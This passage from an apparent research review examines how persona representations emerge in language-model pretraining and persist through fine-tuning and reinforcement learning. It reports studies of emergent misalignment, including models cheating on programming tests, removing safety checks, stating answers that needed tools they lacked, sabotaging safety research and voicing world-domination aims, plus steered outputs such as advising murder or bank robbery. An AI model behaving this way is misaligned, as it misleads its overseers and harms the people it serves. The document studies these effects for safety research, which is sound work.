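Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 publicly released checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The checkpoints were saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training. The traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model couldn't write coherent text that showed a trait, so the method had nothing to average. The traits may have been represented earlier in a form the method cannot detect.

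Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the effect of the evil vector had leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, almost as soon as they could measure it, while humor had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. They attribute the order to how common and simple each trait is in web text, but they didn't count examples in the training data. They also steered less strongly for humor, with a vector 0.3 times as long as a typical activation, which may explain part of the difference.

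In one example from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, Alex has to deal with business competitors. The unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. When steered with the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them, which scored 89.5 for evil.

The sycophancy samples are less convincing. In one prompt, Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The steered model wrote that Alex "would be told that it was", and that his clients were happy and loved him. In another sample, Alex receives the praise. The judge scored these texts 79 and 77 for sycophancy, although Alex flatters nobody in either. The early vector may represent something closer to general approval than to a person who says what others want to hear.

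Human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons, but they only had to pick which of two texts showed more of a trait, and the judge had given those texts very different scores. A pleasant text that only resembles sycophancy could pass this check.

The vectors changed considerably after they first appeared, and most of the change happened early. At the earliest usable checkpoint, their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was about 0.3. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to 0, so the early and final vectors are related but far from identical.

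The text used to compute the vectors also changed during pretraining. The researchers had a language model sort the evil continuations into psychologist Roy Baumeister's four categories of motive: harm as a means to an end, wounded pride, idealism and sadism. Sadism became more common early in pretraining, while wounded pride and idealism stayed rare throughout. In the sycophantic continuations, Alex became less likely to avoid a problem by answering indirectly.

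Vectors from base checkpoints, even those from very early in pretraining, also steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, though later ones generally worked better. The effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly during direct preference optimization, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. Post-training did leave these vectors usable, but the study covered only four traits, too few to show that the whole assistant character was already present in the base model.

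### Other prompts and a second model

The researchers also extracted evil vectors from two other kinds of text. In one, Alex gives cruel advice in short dialogues. In the other, the model reads several stories about malicious people and then writes its own. The table shows how many points each vector added to the evil score, compared with no steering.

| Text used to extract the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
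|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three combined | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

Every effect was statistically significant except the dialogue vector's effect on stories. But the three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5, and they produced different kinds of evil. The description vector more often produced wounded pride, while the dialogue vector more often produced idealism and rarely produced sadism.

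The choice of judge doesn't explain the different directions. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the vector for each kind of text stayed almost the same (cosine similarities of about 0.93 or more). But the ranking of the methods depended on the judge. The description vector had the largest average effect with GPT-4.1-mini, while the dialogue vector had the largest with DeepSeek.

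If the model had a single representation of an evil person, all three methods should have found roughly the same direction. The model may represent several kinds of evil character, or each vector may combine malice with features of the text it came from, and the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different tokenizer and training mixture. Vectors worked from the earliest checkpoint available, at 1.4% of training. That checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, about 16 times as many as OLMo-3 needed, so the result doesn't show whether traits appear as early in Apertus as in OLMo-3.

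The vectors again became more stable during pretraining, and most of them steered the finished assistant, but vectors for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect. Humor was easier to steer than in OLMo-3, so the order in which traits become usable may depend on the model or its data.

### Recognizing an author from text alone

Author recognition tests whether a base model can infer a source without being given a description of it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tests this without training the models to recognize authors.

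The researchers first had an instruction-tuned model rewrite every text in a plain, neutral style. They then gave a base model both versions of one text by a candidate author, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measured the probability it assigned to the disputed text's original wording. They repeated this for each candidate's texts and chose the candidate with the highest average score. The neutral version already supplies most of the content, so a candidate's text raises the probability mainly if its style matches.

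Small differences in loss per token add up over a whole text. Suppose the disputed text has 300 tokens, and its loss is 2.10 bits per token after a text by author A and 2.15 after one by author B. The total difference is 15 bits, so the model assigns the disputed text a probability about 33,000 times as high after A's text as after B's.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama base model identified the author of English fan fiction from nine candidates 89% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. The best comparison system, which had been trained specifically on authorship, reached 76%, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 72%.

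A harder test had 5 to 20 candidate authors. The disputed stories were set in a different fictional world from the candidates' samples, so character names couldn't reveal the author. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of the trained systems and about 8% for guessing. On a noisy collection of corporate emails, accuracy was only 21%, and larger models did no better than small ones.

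In a Polish version of the harder test, the same model's accuracy was 52%. The model was trained mainly on English, with the same objective for both languages, so the drop fits the data-based account. But the model that wrote the neutral versions may also have been worse at Polish, and the best trained system also did worse on the Polish version.

Miralles-González and colleagues also tried leaving out the neutral versions, so that the model predicted one text after another. This made little difference when texts by the same author shared a topic, but performance dropped sharply when they didn't. This setup is closer to ordinary use, in which a model continues a page of text. In that setting, much of what looks like recognition of an author may be recognition of a topic.

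*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) shows how much a paper's topic can reveal about who wrote it. Given the full text of 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named at least one author for 76% of them. Given only the title and abstract and asked who works on the topic, it still named an author for 53%. Opus 5.5 is post-trained, so these figures are weak evidence about base models, but any test of author recognition needs a similar baseline for what a model can guess from the topic.

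### Predicting an author and answering questions about one

A base model can use information about an author in its predictions and still answer questions about the author badly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts written by people or by AI systems. He asked the models who wrote each text and compared their answers with the predictions of linear probes on their activations and of classifiers that used only word frequencies.

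The table gives the approximate chance that each method scores a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one, converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores. Guessing would give 50%. The probe figures are medians over base and post-trained models, and the answer figures are medians over base models alone.

| Texts | Word frequencies | Probes | Base models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
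| Short chat messages | 89% | 83% | 44% |
| Newspaper segments | at least 99% | 97% | 51% |
| Textbook summaries | at least 99% | over 99% | 56% |

The probes separated the texts well, but word frequencies separated them about as well or better. On the chat messages, a probe on the average of the models' input embeddings (the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it) reached about 85%. The probes may therefore not have found any representation of an author.

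The probes also failed to generalize across kinds of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, the probes tended to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. If the models had a general representation of an AI author, we might expect a probe trained on one kind of text to work on the other.

The same concern applies to studies of other traits. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations with Llama-2-Chat with 91% to 98% accuracy. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the wording of the conversations alone predicts every attribute almost as well. Two language models wrote the conversations while playing users of each type, which may have made the differences in wording unusually clear.

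A model may also infer an author's group when it can't identify the individual. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes Wyss and Overdorf's audit of authorship attribution on social media. When they removed the true author from the candidates, the people wrongly chosen tended to share the author's demographic traits. An ideal predictor with an incomplete list of sources would behave similarly, but the audit concerns classification, not how a base model continues a text.

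A brief literature search found no direct test of whether base models infer a writer's region or expertise. The closest evidence on expertise comes from Karvonen's chess models, which estimated a player's skill from moves alone.

### What counts as a persona

Some researchers define a persona as any context or process behind a text that, when recognized, helps a model predict the text. Under this definition, an automated weather bulletin has a persona, and so does an encyclopedia article, even if fifty editors wrote it and no single person holds all its views. Others reserve the word for sources with beliefs and aims, which excludes the bulletin and makes the encyclopedia article a borderline case.

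The choice of definition affects whether personas are attributed to the training objective or to the data. Under the broad definition, the artificial languages and biased coins in synthetic experiments count as personas, so next-token prediction can produce personas without any human text, provided that the data contain several sources to tell apart. Under the narrow definition, those experiments show only that models infer the source of their data, and personas require data from agents almost by definition. Karvonen's results suggest that these data need not be human prose.

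The broad definition also makes evidence easier to find. A base model that writes formally after an encyclopedia article and casually after a forum post has switched personas in the broad sense, even if it represents nothing about a person. The narrow sense also requires the model to carry over something like a belief or an aim. For example, after several posts by someone who distrusts doctors, it might predict that the person will refuse a vaccine, even though the posts never mentioned vaccines.

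The traits Moskvoretskii and colleagues study don't fit either definition neatly. Malice involves an aim, but humor is a manner of writing that people with opposite beliefs can share. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "character" and "role", and that their own analysis covers only traits.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) defines a persona in a way that is easier to test, as a hidden state that groups contexts by the agent they imply and affects what the model writes. A model must therefore infer this state from the context and then use it. Author recognition is evidence of inference but doesn't locate a state inside the model. Steering shows that a direction affects the writing, but the researchers found that direction using prompts that named the trait.

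Researchers could give a base model unlabeled pages by malicious and kind writers, matched for subject, and measure whether its activations move along the evil vector. They could then remove the component of the activations along that vector and check whether the model still continues the malicious writer's text in character.

### What early emergence can show

Moskvoretskii and colleagues take the early appearance of persona vectors as a sign that the vectors are useful for next-token prediction. That is plausible, since nobody labeled the traits in the training data. But representing malice helps prediction only if the text contains consistently malicious characters. OLMo-3 was trained to predict diverse text from the first step, so useful traits could appear early whether simulator-like behavior comes from the objective or from the text.

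Thirteen billion tokens is a lot of text, even though 0.22% sounds small. It is 13 million documents if a typical document has 1,000 tokens, whereas Andreas's experiment used 10,000 short articles. By the time a usable vector could be extracted from OLMo-3, the model had probably been trained on text by a very large number of people.

Checkpoints would be more informative if researchers also varied the order of the documents. They could train two models with the same objective on the same collection, one with the documents in random order and the other with 50 billion tokens of technical manuals before any fiction or forum posts. If the evil vector appeared at 13 billion tokens in the first model but only after the manuals ended in the second, the kind of text would explain the timing. If it appeared at the same point in both, general language ability would be a better explanation.

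This comparison needs a method that doesn't depend on what the models write, because a model trained only on manuals might fail to write about Alex. Researchers could have every checkpoint read the same human-written passages about cruel and kind people and compute the vector from its activations. They could use the same vector in every model to check whether a difference comes from the representation or only from how well each model writes.

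Researchers could also vary the mixture of documents, training one model on whole documents and another on documents assembled from paragraphs by different writers about the same subject. Both would train on the same sentences, but in the assembled documents, a writer's character would not persist beyond a paragraph. The data-based account predicts that an author's earlier pages would help the second model less. Researchers could measure this benefit at each checkpoint with Miralles-González and colleagues' method. They could also apply the method to the existing OLMo-3 checkpoints to test whether author recognition appears at the same time as the persona vectors.

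The effect of a change in training data may be hard to detect before post-training. Throughout pretraining, Minder and colleagues gave plain-text multiple-choice questions to models trained with and without the assistant's written reflections. On the constitution questions, the two stayed almost indistinguishable and ended at 52.1% and 49.3%. On the moral dilemmas, the gap was only 2.8 points before post-training and about 18 points after it, so the added text had an effect that these questions barely detected in the base model. Studies of checkpoints should therefore prompt for the character of interest or examine the activations directly, because a base model's default answers may come from some other character.

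## What happens to personas when training goes beyond prediction

Post-training changes a model that has already learned from human text. Supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues keeps the loss from pretraining but applies it to a much narrower range of text. Reinforcement learning changes the objective, and an answer can earn a high score even if no human would have written it.

Knowing whether persona simulation comes from the objective or the corpus isn't enough to predict whether it will last once training stops rewarding prediction. Suppose a model can write as a nurse or as a pirate, and reinforcement learning then scores only its answers to algebra problems. Losing the ability to write as a pirate would not raise the score, so the ability may survive even if it came from the prediction objective, because nothing in the training removes it. Even if it came from the corpus, which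 the model has already learned from, it could disappear by accident if training changes the same parameters to improve the algebra.

If a model still simulates personas after long reinforcement learning, it can keep that ability without the prediction loss. But it might never have acquired the ability without that loss, or without text by many different people.

### Selecting one character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expect persona simulation to continue after pretraining. In their persona selection model, post-training refines the Assistant, but the Assistant remains a character like the others from pretraining. Each training dialogue is evidence about who the Assistant is, making a character more likely if it would probably have given the trained answer and less likely otherwise.

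The persona selection model offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives a 90% probability to a careful Assistant, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that these characters would add an unrequested security hole 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one training example with such a hole, the probabilities become 9%, 43% and 48% by Bayes' rule. After two, the malicious character's probability is 92%. Malicious characters also do harm in other ways, so the change affects answers about many subjects.

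If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might write it equally often, and the example would be no evidence about the Assistant's character. Consistent with this, Marks and colleagues report that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat.

However, the outcome in such an example depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Many programmers write insecure code out of carelessness. If the careless character also added a hole 50% of the time, it would remain nine times as likely as the malicious one, however many examples the model saw. The persona selection model could then have explained a harmless result just as easily. Betley and colleagues' examples do look more deliberate than ordinary mistakes, but a prediction made before the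 experiment would have been better evidence.

This objection is weaker for another example. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. Most people who used those names lived at that time, so the change is consistent with the model imitating a different kind of writer.

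Marks and colleagues also cite studies of models' activations as evidence that the Assistant reuses what the model learned in pretraining. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about characters who face one. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' persona vectors from base checkpoints also suggest reuse, since they still steered the finished assistant. But researchers may find it easier to interpret features left over from pretraining than new ones, so, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, such studies may overestimate how much a model reuses.

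### How much the Assistant explains

Even if the Assistant is a character, its traits may not explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

Between these extremes, post-training might add a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. A model trained to keep users engaged could switch characters whenever the user seemed bored. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it, so studying each character's personality would not reveal this goal.

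In one experiment, a user offers the model two tasks and flips a coin to decide between them. Heads means calculating a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result, so the model has to continue the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different pairs of tasks, it generally favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave both results about the same probability.

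Post-training therefore changed what the model predicted even when the Assistant was not speaking. This counts against the idea that the finished model is still a neutral predictor that has only learned more about one character. It doesn't prove that the model has goals of its own, because the Assistant's preferences may affect the other text it predicts.

### Longer reinforcement learning

The persona selection model may become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal without human examples, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior that does not come from a persona. If developers train a language model for long enough on tasks unlike anything in the corpus, its behavior may stop resembling that of any character it learned from text.

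A formula shows how this could happen. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose a model writes as one character 99% of the time and earns a reward of 0 for those answers. It writes as a second character 1% of the time and earns a reward of 1. If β is 1, the second character's share rises only to 2.7%. If β is 0.2, it rises to 60%, and if β is 0.1, to 99.6%. With a strong penalty, training gently reweights the characters from pretraining, much as the persona selection model describes. With a weak one, the original probabilities hardly matter, and training can favor answers that almost no author would have written.

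Some critics think this shift is already visible. The quality of a model's answer used to depend heavily on how the user phrased the question, as one would expect if the phrasing determined which author the model imitated. It now depends on phrasing much less. But a model can differ from its base model and still play a character. For example, post-training teaches Claude a special syntax for using software tools. No person in the corpus knew this syntax, but the model may treat it as something the Assistant character knows.

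That reply protects the persona selection model from one objection but also makes it harder to test. If every new skill counts as something the Assistant has learned, no skill can be evidence against the account. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the account will continue to hold. They report that the scale of post-training increased substantially in 2025. They did not have the impression that this made the account worse at predicting behavior, but they did not measure this.

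### What instruction tuning removes

A model can still represent many characters after it stops adapting its writing to them. Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of personas that adapts to the apparent speaker, and argue that instruction tuning makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the dialogue. In the two-author example, a base model that has just read "colour" would usually write "colour" again, while an assistant tuned to use American spelling would write "color" after either author.

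Kang and colleagues had base and tuned models write a human speaker's next turn, eight times per dialogue, and compared the results with what people had written. One of their measures was MAUVE, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two collections of text match. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and two collections of chatbot conversations, while the tuned models scored substantially lower. The tuned models' eight attempts at the same turn were also more alike in wording and meaning than the base models' were. The study did not directly measure how well the models infer the speaker.

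In a travel-planning task, the user, played by either a person or a model, had a private list of preferences. When the assistant opened one exchange with a greeting, the person and the base model both replied that they were well and said thanks, but the tuned model asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, tuned models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per turn as base models or people.

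Evidence about the order of conversational moves, such as making a request and then giving information, is weaker. Kang and colleagues measured how far the models' three-move sequences diverged from human ones, where 0 means no difference. The larger base models scored 0.325 to 0.331. Of two instruction-tuned versions of these models, one scored 0.346 and the other scored 0.321, slightly closer to people than its base model. A version trained for reasoning scored 0.389.

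The prompts differed too. The base models continued the dialogue, while the tuned models were instructed to simulate a user. Part of the difference may therefore come from how a tuned model responds to that instruction.

Kang and colleagues paired a base model with a tuned model to restore the variety. The base model writes several candidate replies, and the tuned model chooses one without editing it. The pair's MAUVE scores were nearly the same as the base models', and its replies were almost as varied. Its sequences of moves diverged less from human ones (0.280) than those of any single model.

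The improvement in the sequences suggests that the tuned model can still recognize a plausible human reply, even if it would not write one itself. But the variety comes from the base model, so using the two models together does not show that the tuned model could recover that variety.

### Rewarding bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of whether a model keeps several characters after post-training. The original experiment fine-tuned models on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

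Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the bad advice word by word, so it can't show what happens without prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader scored each answer, rewarding insecure code or inaccurate advice, and the model received only that score. The model became broadly misaligned in several of these experiments, and a version without safety training became substantially more misaligned.

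Before this training, o3-mini's reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or characters such as AntiGPT. The score contained no description of these characters, so the model had presumably learned about them in earlier training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that a model produces. If the model gives bad advice more often when it plays a villain, its villain answers earn more reward, so training makes the villain more likely.

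GPT-4o's activations fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature that most affected misalignment was usually active in toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several other influential features represented sarcasm, so the change may not come from a single evil character.

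Other reinforcement learning had a narrower effect. A model from the o3-mini family learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time, but gave no misaligned answers on the main test. It became more likely, however, to remove safety checks and to state answers that would have required tools it didn't have. This differs from the world-domination result that Marks and colleagues describe. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and tests were different, but learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned.

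The experiments with o3-mini give the clearest evidence that persona representations can persist and affect behavior under an objective that doesn't reward prediction. They don't show how the model acquired those representations.

### Villains in human text

If the villains come from pretraining, fine-tuning on human-written text about villains might bring them out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first fine-tuned four models on harmful advice and found features that became more active. Steering with one of these features made Google's Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time. Randomly chosen features from the same set almost never had such an effect in the three models where the researchers tested them.

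They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the influential features. These included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Because the models' pretraining data are not public, these documents only show what kind of text could have produced the features.

For three of the models, the researchers selected the most relevant documents and made two kinds of training data from them. For the first kind, one language model wrote a prompt to match each document, and another removed web formatting but kept as much of the author's wording as possible. For the second, a language model wrote a new dialogue using each document only as inspiration. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate. The first row used 5,400 examples, and the others used 1,000.

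| Text used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice written by a language model | 25% to 35% | 4% to 7% |
| Human-written documents, reformatted | 4.6% | 32% |
| Synthetic dialogues inspired by those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic dialogues inspired by random documents | 4.0% | Similar to the row above |

The human-written documents mostly damaged the models' coherence. The synthetic dialogues had a clearer effect, even when the researchers trained one model on documents found with another model's features. The comparison with random documents shows that both the subject matter and the format contributed.

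The reformatted documents were also answers to prompts, so putting a text in the assistant's turn was not enough. A short story about a villain is an odd answer to a question, whereas in a synthetic dialogue the assistant itself gives villainous advice. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, much like the persona binding in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

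Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the models responded to the form of the dialogues or to some property of text written by language models. Human-written dialogues with the same content would help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code, wrong mathematics and other human-written answers, and found misalignment below 1% after excluding models that had become too incoherent. This doesn't settle the question, because those answers were mostly ordinary errors rather than villainous advice.

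These failures don't count against human text as the original source of the personas. A model may need billions of words by different people to learn what villains are like, and then only a few thousand examples to learn that the assistant is one. Fine-tuning on 1,000 documents tests the second step, but the data-based account is mainly about the first.

### Selecting a villain or losing the rest of the cast

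The persona selection model implies that a misaligned model could still play its other characters normally. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general ability to represent and play characters. They gave GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models descriptions of 100 characters and had them answer 30 questions about moral values as each character. Each model answered each question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

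Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. The models also answered less consistently when the same character faced the same question again. The consistency measure fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. Much of the loss therefore came from narrow fine-tuning in general.

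The problem was not a loss of general knowledge, since none of the models showed a statistically detectable drop on a test of academic subjects. GPT-4o also still followed simple instructions perfectly when it had no character to play.

"Collapse" may be too strong a word, though, because the models still distinguished the characters. The differences between characters' average answers grew by 70% after training on insecure code, whereas a model that could no longer tell characters apart would give them all the same average answers. But the models portrayed the characters more crudely and less consistently.

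Costa and Vicente also examined Qwen3-235B's activations as it read 1,000 character descriptions. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupy:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If the differences are spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio is 10. If one direction accounts for 91% of the variance and the other nine for 1% each, the ratio is about 1.2. The version trained on insecure code had a lower ratio than both the original and the version trained on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. The result fits the cruder portrayals, but it comes from a single training run for each kind of code.

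Kang and colleagues' results are also limited because all four models in the study were already assistants before the extra fine-tuning. The models could still play different characters when a prompt described those characters. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model less likely to adopt a personality it has to infer from a dialogue, without preventing it from adopting one the user requests.

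### Whether the effect is robust

Some of the evidence for persona selection comes from how easily researchers can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to return a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely to normal. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. If both the normal and the misaligned persona remain in the model, a small amount of data could be enough to switch between them.

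Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question this evidence in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered after about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned when the risky advice returned, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

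They also failed to confirm that a sudden change in the fine-tuned parameters marks the moment misalignment appears. The parameters changed abruptly during the first round of training but not in later rounds, even when the model's behavior changed.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment itself. They mainly tested one model on one dataset, and they did not repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment with secure code. But response length is a simple alternative explanation for a fast recovery, and other researchers studying recovery should rule it out before they treat the recovery as a switch between personas.

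The usual test of misalignment is also small. Rao and colleagues, like Vetter and colleagues, used eight open-ended questions and had another language model judge many answers to each. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A model that became more coherent but no more malicious could therefore appear more misaligned, because more of its harmful answers would pass the coherence threshold.

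### Separating a new objective from narrow text

Most of the losses in these studies don't show what happens when a model is no longer trained to predict text. Costa and Vicente's models learned from example answers, which narrowed their training text but left their objective much the same. Kang and colleagues compared models before and after all of post-training, which often combines example dialogues with reinforcement learning.

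Researchers could separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the text by training three copies of one base model. One would learn to predict an assistant's answers, another would get rewards for writing similar answers, and the third would continue to train on web text for the same amount of computation. At regular intervals, the researchers would measure how much seeing several pages by an unfamiliar author helps each copy predict that author's next page.

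Suppose the pages save 15 bits at the start and still save 15 in the third copy. If the saving falls to 8 bits in both other copies, the focus on one character would explain the loss better than the change of objective. If it falls to 14 bits in the copy that predicts answers and to 5 in the copy that gets rewards, the new objective is probably responsible for most of the loss.

To study how models acquire the ability to simulate different people, researchers would have to start with a model that lacks it. They could pretrain a model on text from a single source, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for adapting to many different speakers. If it learned to adapt to speakers who were not in its training, next-token prediction over diverse human text would not be the only way to acquire the ability. But if a language model gave the rewards, it could pass on what it had learned from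 human text.
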